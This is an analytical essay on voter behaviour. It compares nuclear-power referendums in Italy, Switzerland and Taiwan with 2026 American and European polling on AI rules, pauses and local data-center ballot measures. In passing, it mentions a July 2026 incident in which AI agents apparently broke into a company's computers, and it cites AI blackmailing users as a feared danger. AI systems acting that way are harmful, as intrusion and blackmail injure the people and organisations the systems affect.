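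In a June 2011 referendum, about 94 percent of Italian voters opposed new nuclear plants. The turnout quorum inflated that share because it gave supporters of nuclear power a reason to stay home. Still, turnout was about 55 percent, so roughly half of the electorate voted to repeal the law allowing the plants. The ballot also covered water privatization and a law that let ministers postpone their own trials, and many people came to vote against Berlusconi. His prediction that the fear of nuclear power would pass was reasonable, since Giorgia Meloni's government approved a bill to bring nuclear power back in 2025.

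### A pause but not an exit

Switzerland has voted on nuclear power so often that the same country can serve as its own comparison.

| Date | Latest major accident | Proposed restriction | Support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | None | Local voters must approve plants | 48.8 |
| September 1984 | Three Mile Island, 5 years before | No further plants | 45.0 |
| September 1990 | Chernobyl, 4 years before | No new plants for ten years | 54.5 |
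| September 1990 | Chernobyl, 4 years before | Phase out nuclear power | 47.1 |
| May 2003 | Chernobyl, 17 years before | No new plants for ten more years | 41.6 |
| May 2003 | Chernobyl, 17 years before | Close every plant after 30 years | 33.7 |
| November 2016 | Fukushima, 5 years before | Close every plant after 45 years | 45.8 |
| May 2017 | Fukushima, 6 years before | No new plants, subsidies for renewables | 58.2 |

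On 23 September 1990, Swiss voters approved a ten-year ban on new nuclear plants and rejected a phase-out of nuclear power. At least 7 voters in 100 must have supported the ban but not the phase-out. The phase-out was harder to support because nuclear plants produced about 40 percent of the country's electricity, and closing them meant finding and paying for a replacement. The ban stopped almost nothing, because the only big project still in dispute, at Kaiseraugst near Basel, had collapsed in the late 1980s after two decades of protest. The state had paid its builders 350 million francs to give it up. The ban was also temporary, so voters who were unsure about nuclear power could support it without settling the question. The five-year ban on GM crops that voters approved in 2005 had much the same advantages.

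Estimates of Chernobyl's effect on the 1990 vote depend on which 1990 proposal is compared with the 1984 initiative, which would have permanently banned new plants. The moratorium did 9.5 points better than that initiative, but it was temporary. The phase-out was permanent and did only about 2 points better, although it was more drastic than the 1984 initiative. The accident therefore probably added between a few points and ten, and the moratorium's milder design may have mattered as much.

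By 2003 the gain had disappeared, with support for a pause and for closing plants each 13 points lower than in 1990. The proposal to extend the pause was somewhat stricter than the original because it would also have put extra hurdles in the way of plants over 40 years old, but that doesn't explain why the phase-out lost just as much support when its aim had hardly changed. Switzerland's history also suggests that an accident may not be enough to cause alarm. An underground experimental reactor at Lucens partly melted down in January 1969, and over the next three years the first commercial plants began operating without much protest.

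Four weeks before Fukushima, 51 percent of voters in the canton of Bern backed a new nuclear plant in an advisory vote. The Swiss government suspended applications for new plants within days of the accident and decided in May 2011 to phase out nuclear power. National votes came later. In 2016 voters rejected a Green initiative that would have forced three of the five reactors to close the following year. In 2017, 58 percent approved parliament's energy law, which banned new plants, let existing ones run as long as they were safe, and charged households a little more for electricity to subsidize renewables. Laws from parliament usually have advantages over initiatives, so Fukushima can't explain all of that support.

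### How far opinion moved and how long it lasted

The Dutch psychologist Bas Verplanken was already surveying people about nuclear energy when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, so he could question the same people before and after. In *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989), he reported that their attitudes became more negative right after the accident and soon recovered a little, but were still more negative than before the accident about a year and a half later.

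The widest survey on Fukushima is a WIN-Gallup International poll of more than 34,000 people in 47 countries, taken in the month after the accident. On average, support for nuclear energy fell from 57 to 49 percent and opposition rose from 32 to 43 percent. In Japan, support fell from 62 to 39 percent. The "before" figures are shaky because people were recalling what they had thought before the earthquake, and some may have adjusted the memory to fit their new opinion.

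For *Acceptance of Nuclear Power* (2013), Michael Siegrist and Vivianne Visschers surveyed the same Swiss people a few months before the Fukushima accident, just after it and half a year later. Acceptance fell, but only moderately. People's attitudes before the accident were a good guide to their attitudes afterward, and most supporters of nuclear power still supported it.

Government action after an accident can also shorten its effect on voters. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2015), in *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics*, found that Germans worried more about the environment after Fukushima. The worry declined once the government had shut the oldest reactors and promised to close the others, particularly among Green voters and people living near those reactors. A fall in concern may therefore mean that people got what they wanted,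 and it is weak evidence of whether they would accept new plants.

German policy moved much further than opinion did. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors in autumn 2010. Days after Fukushima, it ordered the oldest ones to shut down. Two weeks after the accident, the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg to lead a state government for the first time. By the summer, Germany had a law to close every reactor. A ten-point shift in the polls can be enough to frighten a government with elections coming, even if most voters have not changed their minds.

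### When people fear a power cut

Voters may also react to accidents at other kinds of power plants. In August 2017, a mistake at a gas-fired power station cut off electricity to more than six million households in Taiwan, where the law required all reactors to close by 2025. In November 2018, about 59 percent of voters chose to repeal that deadline. On the same day, about 78 percent voted to keep a ban on food from the region around Fukushima, so they had not forgotten the accident there. Parliament removed the deadline, but the government, led by the Democratic Progressive Party, which has opposed nuclear power since its founding, let the reactors' operating licenses expire anyway.

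In a 2018 referendum in Taiwan, 59 percent of voters took the pro-nuclear side. In December 2021, 47 percent voted to resume building the Lungmen nuclear plant, which the government had mothballed after large protests in 2014. In August 2025, 74 percent voted to reopen the Maanshan plant, though the proposal missed its quorum. Changes in turnout explain these swings better than any major accident does.

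| Taiwanese vote | For nuclear power (% of votes) | For nuclear power (% of electorate) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018, repeal the 2025 deadline | 59 | 30 |
| December 2021, finish Lungmen | 47 | 19 |
| August 2025, reopen Maanshan | 74 | 22 |

Party loyalty explains much of the rest. In 2021 the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, backed a yes vote on Lungmen and on three unrelated proposals, about pork imports, a gas terminal and the timing of referendums. Yes won between 47 and 49 percent of the vote on all four. Voters' views on reactors and pork were very unlikely to match so closely, so most people were probably voting for or against the government.

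In Switzerland, a similar fear may undo the 2017 ban on new nuclear plants. The "Stop the Blackout" initiative would put the security of the electricity supply in the constitution and allow new nuclear plants. The government opposed the initiative but responded with a law to lift the ban, which parliament passed on 18 June 2026, according to News.at's *Schweizer Parlament hebt AKW-Neubauverbot auf* (2026). The initiative's committee then withdrew it on condition that the law survives, according to SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»: Initiative bedingt zurückgezogen*. Opponents collected 131,793 signatures to force a referendum on the law, which will take place on 28 February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

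Both sides are now asking voters to act on a forecast. Supporters of new plants warn of winters without enough electricity. Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026) puts the winter gap in domestic production at 6.8 terawatt-hours for 2025–26, about a fifth of what the country used. Imports have covered the gap so far, so a blackout remains a prediction. The ban's defenders do call reactors dangerous, but most of the argument in Nein zu neuen AKW's *Abstimmung am 28. Februar 2027* (2026) is about money. They say a plant would cost 10 to 40 billion francs, that taxpayers or electricity customers would have to pay, and that it would deliver no power for at least twenty years. Fifteen years after Fukushima, even the campaign against reactors seems to think voters worry more about the price than about a meltdown.

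Opinion has shifted somewhat. In a gfs.bern poll in the spring of 2026, 50 percent supported the law to lift the ban and 44 percent opposed it. Support for the initiative itself had risen from 46 to 55 percent in a year. The electricity industry's association paid for the poll, which surveyed 1,015 voters and has a margin of error of about 3 points. The pollster Urs Bieri told SRF's *Atomkraft* that people doubt whether renewables will be enough but still doubt whether nuclear power is safe, which leaves the country split in half as before. The parties are divided too. In late November, the Centre party's delegates came out against lifting the ban (Rosch 2026, *Atom-Showdown in Winterthur*). Status quo bias should also help the ban this time, since a no vote keeps it.

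### Does it take a disaster?

Publics sometimes restrict a technology before any disaster. Austria and Montana both voted for nuclear restrictions in November 1978, before any famous accident, and California's legislature had acted two years earlier. Still, voters seem more likely to approve restrictions soon after an accident. Oregon in 1980, Italy in 1987 and 2011, and Switzerland in 1990 and 2017 all approved them within about six years of one, while Swiss voters rejected very similar restrictions before Chernobyl and again 17 years after it.

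The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because campaigners choose when to start. Swiss opponents of nuclear power launched both 1990 initiatives after Chernobyl, when they could expect more signatures and more votes. Some initiatives that would have failed in quieter years may never have reached the ballot, which would make the record overstate how well warnings do. Only the 2011 Italian vote avoids this problem, but there the accident's effect is hard to separate from the effects of the turnout quorum and Berlusconi.

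Proposals to close nuclear plants have also usually failed after accidents. Sweden's fastest exit option, Maine's closure proposal and the Swiss phase-outs of 1990 and 2016 all lost within six years of an accident. In each case people were already using the electricity. An accident makes a harm seem more likely, which raises *p* in the earlier inequality, but it does not reduce *c*, the cost of giving up a plant that works. Customers of Sacramento's public utility did vote to shut the working Rancho Seco reactor in 1989, but the California Senate committee attributes that to years of unreliable and expensive operation.

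An accident usually adds perhaps five or ten points of support for a few years. That is enough to change the result when a warning alone has already persuaded nearly half of voters, as in Switzerland in 1979, but not when it has persuaded only a third, as in California in 1976. Three Mile Island had this effect without killing anybody, and the AI incidents of 2026 could do the same.

Only what becomes law while people are paying attention lasts. Austria's nuclear ban had been in force for more than seven years when Chernobyl ended serious attempts to reverse it. California's has no end date, so its supporters have never had to win another vote to keep it. The Swiss moratorium ran out in 2000, and when its supporters asked for ten more years, nearly three in five voters voted no.

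## What do polls on AI rules measure?

The United States has no federal ballot measures, so polls are the main evidence of whether Americans would approve a national limit on AI. Most polls find that large majorities support strict rules, but popular initiatives usually lose support once opponents start to campaign.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development, 86 percent said yes and 9 percent said no.

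The 73 percent combines the 38 percent of respondents who were very concerned with the 35 percent who were only somewhat concerned. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) described both groups as afraid. A stricter question gets a much lower figure. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in late May and early June thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct.

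A mid-September poll that several outlets covered falls in between. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) attributes it to Politico. Two other articles describe what appears to be the same poll in milder terms. *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) refers to what AI could do, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two thirds see a moderate risk.

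The same people could have given all these answers. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent can be concerned about it without thinking it likely, and in the earlier inequality a small *p* is enough to justify a costly rule when *h* is enormous.

Random guessing can't explain the 86 percent support for safety standards. In Converse's model, people without an opinion answer at random. Even if all 9 percent who said no were guessing, only another 9 percent would have guessed yes, so at least 77 percent actually supported the standards. But people without an opinion may lean toward yes, because few want to tell an interviewer that they oppose safety.

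The question also leaves out who would write the standards, which companies they would apply to and what would happen to a company that didn't meet them. Supporters of Amodei's waiting periods and supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill could both answer yes.

### Slowing down or stopping

Quinnipiac University also asked people which of four options for what American AI companies should do came closest to their own view. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose slowing down. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two options or gave no answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll published twelve days earlier, also concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

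Polls that ask a yes-or-no question find about twice as much support for stopping. In September, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill and found that 68 percent backed it. Common Dreams reports that 25 percent were opposed, and that support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans. A year earlier, a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organized the Statement on Superintelligence, found just under two thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

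In a third poll, the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

| Poll | What people could choose | For stopping, or against building (%) |
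|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or two other options | 30 |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Support or oppose companies building superintelligent AI | 58 |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Support or oppose a pause until safety is proven | Just under 67 |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | 68 |

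Quinnipiac's first option is close to the pause that the institute asked about, but it got less than half as much support. The most likely explanation is that many people who would rather slow down will accept a pause if the only alternative is to continue as now. If so, a stop is the first choice of about 30 percent of Americans, and another 30 to 40 percent would accept one.

The relevant figure depends on who decides. Voters can only say yes or no to a ballot measure, so the higher figure is the better guide to how much support a campaign for a ban would start with. A legislature can choose among milder laws, and 47 percent would most prefer one of those. Opponents of a ban can also campaign for a milder law, as California's legislature in effect did with its nuclear bills in 1976. When voters in Bern could choose between a stricter and a milder solar energy law in 2025, they clearly preferred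 parliament's milder version.

The 68 percent who supported the proposal were also responding to a summary of it. Common Dreams describes what voters heard as a temporary pause and a permanent ban, and mentions neither prison terms nor the six banned traits that might cover tools already on sale. By the calculation used for the safety standards, a lead of 68 to 25 means that only 43 percent of respondents are certain to be real supporters.

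The poll and the bill also use different definitions. Bryson Gillette told people that superintelligent AI is smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. The bill summary by Sanders and Casar includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A voter could therefore oppose the AI described in the poll and still want to keep some systems the bill would ban.

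### What a slower AI would cost

Pollsters often test how firm support is by mentioning a drawback, usually delay, as in Quinnipiac's "even if it slows down AI development". But most Americans would welcome a delay, so for them it is a reason to support the standards. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In it, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly.

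Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a better test from the Axios Harris 100 poll, in which both options had a drawback. Companies could develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs, or develop it quickly and accept mistakes. Respondents chose the slow option by 77 percent to 23. The question still described the delay mildly, whereas an advertisement against a ban would feature a particular cancer drug and a particular patient, as in the Swiss campaign of 1998.

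Support for a careful approach is about as high in polls that mention competition with other countries as in the Harris poll, which did not. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. According to Public Citizen, a 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

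People also rate the race with China below keeping AI under human control when they rate the government's goals one at a time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so about competing with China.

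People answering these questions can choose caution and still assume that their country will stay ahead. A harder question would be whether they would accept a Chinese company building superintelligence first, which is how opponents of an American pause describe the choice. A majority might still choose caution, but the share would probably be below 75 percent.

None of the polls includes a question about losing something people already use, and a growing number of people would face that loss. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 68 percent of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45 percent in late 2024. Among people with jobs, 44 percent use it at work, up from 32 percent.

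Many people hold both favorable and unfavorable views of AI, so a campaign against an AI rule could appeal to the favorable ones. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), 69.5 percent of respondents agreed that AI would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. These shares add up to 121.2 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

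Answers to questions about optimism vary the most from poll to poll. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people in online panels about the future development of AI, and 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic. Two months later, an Economist/YouGov poll asked about AI's effects on society and found 25 percent optimistic and 51 percent pessimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in two months, so most of the gap must come from differences in wording and samples.

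The Program for Public Consultation (2025) polls people in a way that is closer to a campaign. Respondents first read that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, then read the view of experts who disagree, and only then give their opinion. The answers are a poor measure of what people think today, since most have never had such a briefing, but they should be a better guide to what people would think after hearing both sides.

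### Who asks, and whom the question names

Advocacy groups pay for many of these polls. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11 and found that 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute's *New Polling* found that 81 percent of voters in closely contested states favored guardrails and 6 percent favored no regulation. Sponsorship does not seem to have inflated these figures much, because Quinnipiac University, which has no stake, found that 91 percent thought it important to establish guardrails.

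Sponsors have more influence when the question is about a specific bill. The clearest case is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models test them for catastrophic risks and take legal responsibility if they neglected precautions. The AI Policy Institute polled Californians three times that summer using a similar description, and support rose from 59 to 70 percent. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. The Chamber had told respondents that the bill would create a new state agency, that small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars, and that companies and jobs might leave.

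Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so no public vote showed which sponsor's poll was more accurate. The two results are best read as support at the start and end of a campaign. The institute's figure resembles the early lead of California's Proposition 37, on labeling genetically engineered food, and the Chamber's resembles the support left after a long run of negative advertising.

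Examples in a question can also steer people's answers. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Of 2,000 adults, 63 percent said yes, 17 percent said no, and 20 percent were unsure. Given those examples, it is surprising that 37 percent did not say yes.

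Naming the parties could matter more, because voters rely on party cues when a subject is new. Two months later, Demand Progress (2025) polled 2,257 likely voters about federal override, in which Congress would bar states from regulating AI. One question included the statement that Republicans wanted it in the annual defense bill and Democrats opposed including it. Seventy percent of Democrats and 79 percent of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose such a ban on state laws. Party loyalty can't explain why independents were more likely than Democrats to want this.

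Democrats and Republicans are so far fairly close in their views on AI. Rutgers found that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans want strict regulation. The gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll, where 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Party cues may have begun to affect opinion. In Rutgers' surveys from late 2024 to August 2026, overall confidence in AI stayed at 46 percent, but the party with more confidence became the one with less. If that change continues, opinion on strict rules could split along party lines even if overall support stays the same.

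People agree less on who should make the rules. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74 percent of voters in a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, but the Fox News poll of December 2025 found little agreement on who should be in charge. The word "bipartisan" may explain the difference, because it appeals to many people. Distrust of the industry may also play a part, since Quinnipiac University found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

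### Rogue agents, criminals and lost jobs

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence mostly fear systems that act on their own, but that is the main fear of only a minority of people. When Quinnipiac University asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. Another 12 percent gave no opinion, and 2 percent volunteered that there would be no harm.

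Making people choose between these fears hides some overlap. The CBS News poll, which did not make people choose, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Many of them are still more afraid of criminals and hostile governments.

The difference matters for policy because the two dangers call for somewhat different rules. A government could reduce misuse by making companies check their customers or refuse certain requests, even for models already on sale. Limits on autonomous agents would have to cover how companies train and test systems before release. Some polls don't separate the two dangers. The Demand Progress question about danger listed both weapons, which people would build with AI's help, and blackmail, which an AI system might attempt by itself. Most of the 86 percent who supported independent standards may also have been thinking about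 scammers.

Many people worry about work more than either danger. About as many adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21 percent thought it helped. On privacy, the split was 63 to 13, but on people's daily lives, "hurt" led "helped" by only 5 points.

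People who worry about AI therefore fear different things. All of them can support "guardrails", but a ban on superintelligence would do little for somebody who fears identity theft or self-driving trucks.

### After the summer of 2026

The nuclear votes suggest that an accident adds five or ten points of support for a few years. The closest AI equivalent is the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. A pollster has to ask the same question before and after the incident to see whether it changed opinion.

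Quinnipiac University found in March that 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, it found that 53 percent did. The March poll reached 1,397 adults and had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September sample was about as large, the two results could differ by nearly five points by chance alone. A small change in opinion could therefore go undetected, but a rise of ten points would have been visible.

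However, the question does not measure this kind of alarm well. AI agents that break into a company's computers do not obviously affect anyone's day-to-day life, and a person could become frightened for humanity and still find a chatbot useful for recipes. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be the right one to repeat.

Opinion of AI had worsened before the incident. The share expecting it to do more harm than good rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Over the same period, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, and the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 percent (Quinnipiac University, 2026). The largest change was in the share who expected fewer job opportunities,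 which rose from 56 to 70 percent, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026).

In 2026, several pollsters asked a version of the question about the speed of AI development, but no single series covers the summer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is the earliest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll for a new organization that Alex Bores founded after losing a race for Congress in which he was a leading target of the AI industry.

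| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | Too fast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | Adults | 63 |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 6,594 people in online panels | 57 |
| Economist/YouGov, May | Adults | 71 |
| Poll for Bores's group, September | 1,502 registered voters | About 50 |
| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | 64 |

Neither September figure is above the range of the earlier ones, 57 to 71 percent. Some of the variation comes from people who have no view. Pew and Blue Rose recorded about 15 percent as not sure, while nearly everybody in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Among people who picked one, 75 percent in the Pew poll and 67 percent in the Blue Rose poll said "too fast", compared with 65 percent in the AP-NORC poll. The lower AP-NORC figure doesn't necessarily mean that worry fell, because unsure people may choose "about right" when they have to pick.

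Other poll series also show a gradual change. Gallup's (2026) yearly survey with Bentley University found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. Trust in how businesses use AI fell from 31 to 27 percent. Since 2020, Research!America (2026) has asked people to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks, such as job losses and the abuse of data. The share choosing the potential fell from about 52 to 43 percent, the share choosing the risks rose from about 33 to 49, and the share who were not sure fell from around 16 to 9.

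The incident seems to have moved politicians more than the public, as Fukushima did in Germany. Sanders and Casar cited it when they announced their bill, and the leaders of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown the same month.

### Last of thirteen issues

Many voters worry about AI, but few treat it as a priority. In the poll for Bores's group, AI came last on a list of 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Jain reports that only 6 percent of voters put it among their top two issues. In the same survey, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but more than nine in ten of them (25 percent of all voters) left AI out of their top two issues.

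People who tell a pollster that AI is likely to cause extinction may not believe it. The answer has no consequences for them, and those who have never thought about the question may pick whatever sounds serious. But some could believe it and still be consistent in not voting on it. A voter who thinks that nobody in Congress can stop the danger has little reason to vote on it, just as a voter who doubts that a levee will hold has little reason to pay for one. Respondents also rank all issues at once, so someone with a real fear about AI in 2035 may still put this month's rent first.

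Direct questions about candidates give a very different impression. In a January 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 76 percent said they would prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large, according to Public Citizen. The question mentions only one issue and includes a reason to care about it. In a real election, voters choose between named candidates, and most choose by party.

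AI featured in the November 2026 congressional campaign. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for the House in Michigan, argued that even a 5 percent chance of a released bioweapon or a rogue AI hacker was too great a risk, which is almost exactly the precautionary argument. Most of the activity, though, was local and concerned data centers. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that candidates of both parties in that year's races were quicker to support pausing data centers than Democrats with presidential ambitions were.

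There is little sign that AI policy decided many votes for Congress. The Democrats won both chambers, but a voter who wanted strict AI rules had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, taken less than six weeks before the election, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters had found similar distrust of both parties in the spring. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, which may have lost Republicans some votes. But these people very likely disapproved of him on other issues too.

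A politician takes little risk by ignoring 86 percent of the public on rules that restrain AI, because only 6 percent care most about the subject. But one who offends the AI companies can expect well-funded opponents, as Bores found. A ballot measure removes part of this problem because it lets people vote on the rules directly, including those who would never choose a candidate based on them.

### Outside the United States

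British opinion looks much like American opinion. In January 2025, YouGov surveyed more than 2,000 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. It found that 87 percent favored making developers prove their systems safe before release, and 60 percent favored outlawing AI more intelligent than humans. As in the United States, support was higher for proof of safety than for a ban, and a campaign group wrote the questions.

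Europeans may support rules on AI without being hostile to it. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people across the European Union, 84 percent said that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency, and 62 percent had a positive view of robots and AI at work. These questions concerned the workplace, so the answers are weak evidence of support for bans on future systems.

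Opinion in Asia differs more from American opinion. In a Pew survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. American polls are therefore a poor guide to whether Asian voters would accept a pause, and any international agreement would need some Asian governments to join.

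### Answers that survive a change of wording

The firmest finding is that people prefer care over speed. Between 75 and 86 percent choose care, whether the pollster is a university, a broadcaster or an advocacy group, and whether or not the question mentions delay or China. Polls found distrust of both parties on AI in the spring and again in the fall. Two surveys that measured priorities differently both found that AI ranks low, though one was done for a group that wants voters to care more about it.

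Support for stopping development is much less firm, ranging from 30 to 68 percent, mainly depending on whether the poll also offers the option of slowing down. The share who expect a catastrophe ranges from 27 to 73 percent, depending on whether pollsters ask what is likely or what is worrying. Support for a particular bill can also shift by about 40 points when the question includes the opponents' case, as polls on SB 1047 showed.

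People's answers are firmer on principles than on specific measures. The same pattern appeared in Switzerland on environmental responsibility, where most people accepted the aim but feared the proposed measures. A government that imposed safety tests on AI companies could fairly claim that the public wants something like them, but one that banned superintelligence could claim only that most people would accept a ban before hearing about its possible drawbacks.

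## How have voters decided when AI was on the ballot?

No electorate appears to have voted yet on limits to how powerful AI systems may become or how fast companies may build them. The closest attempt was a California initiative, which its sponsor withdrew in February 2026. Voters have decided on data centers, digital rights and electronic identity, and Californians nearly voted on chatbots for children.

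### Forty-one votes on data centers

Companies want many more data centers, which are buildings full of computers, to train and run AI. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures about data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that favored them. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain industrial developments, including data centers.

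| Type of measure | Number | Result | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Partial ban | 12 | Approved | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved | Maine |
| New zoning rules | 2 | Approved | Ohio |
| Voter approval for big projects | 2 | Approved | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Approved | Ohio |
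| Advisory question against data centers | 2 | Approved | Illinois |
| Advisory question for data centers | 7 | Defeated | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning land for a data center | 4 | Defeated | Ohio |
| Adding data centers to an area's permitted uses | 1 | Defeated | Nevada |
| Preliminary agreement with a developer | 1 | Defeated | Ohio |
| Extra review of developments | 1 | Defeated | North Dakota |

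The partial bans allow narrow exceptions or cover only large sites. Many of the Ohio measures set the size threshold at 25 megawatts of electricity.

Few of the votes with published margins were close. *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that a ban in Trenton, Ohio, passed by 80 to 20 percent. About 80 percent of voters in Wilmington rejected each of four rezonings, and more than 87 percent in the village of Perry voted to require financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks. Piqua voters banned data centers by two to one and also recalled three city commissioners, including the mayor, for approving a data center for Meta, as The Highland County Press reported in *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*.

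*Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that in the advisory votes in Illinois, 83 percent of voters in Chouteau Township and nearly 80 percent in Joliet opposed future data centers, and 77.5 percent in Bloomington wanted a moratorium on the largest ones. Bloomington's city council had imposed a six-month pause a few months earlier. Ohio's binding bans won about as much support. The towns differ, but there is no sign that voters backed away when the result was binding, the way Slovenians did on assisted suicide.

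Some of the victories stop less than they seem to. The Trenton ban probably won't affect four Amazon buildings already under construction nearby, though the organizers hope it will keep out eighteen more. In Ashville, Ohio, residents voted on whether to uphold a summary of terms with the developer EdgeConneX, though Rogelberg describes the vote as one to block a campus that was already going up. Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* explains that only four provisions of the document were legally binding, including one that made the company pay for the village's advisers.

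Six other towns had voted earlier in 2026, and all six also chose limits. Port Washington, Wisconsin, was the first, in April (Katzenberger (2026), *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Its residents voted 2,710 to 1,371 to require a public vote before the city could use a special tax district to help finance any project above $10 million (Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*). In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, adopted California's first data center ban, which early results had shown winning easily (Baustin (2026), *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled three more votes for December.

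Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, counts 28 November measures in which a yes limited data centers and 13 in which a yes allowed or supported them. Voters said yes to 27 and no to 14, and nearly every result made it harder to change the place where they lived. Status quo bias usually means that unsure voters vote no, but that can't explain the 27 yes results. It explains them better if voters wanted to preserve their town rather than its laws, like the Washington voters who protected their gas stoves. Harwood voters could not preserve both, because a no kept the law as it was but left the town open to development.

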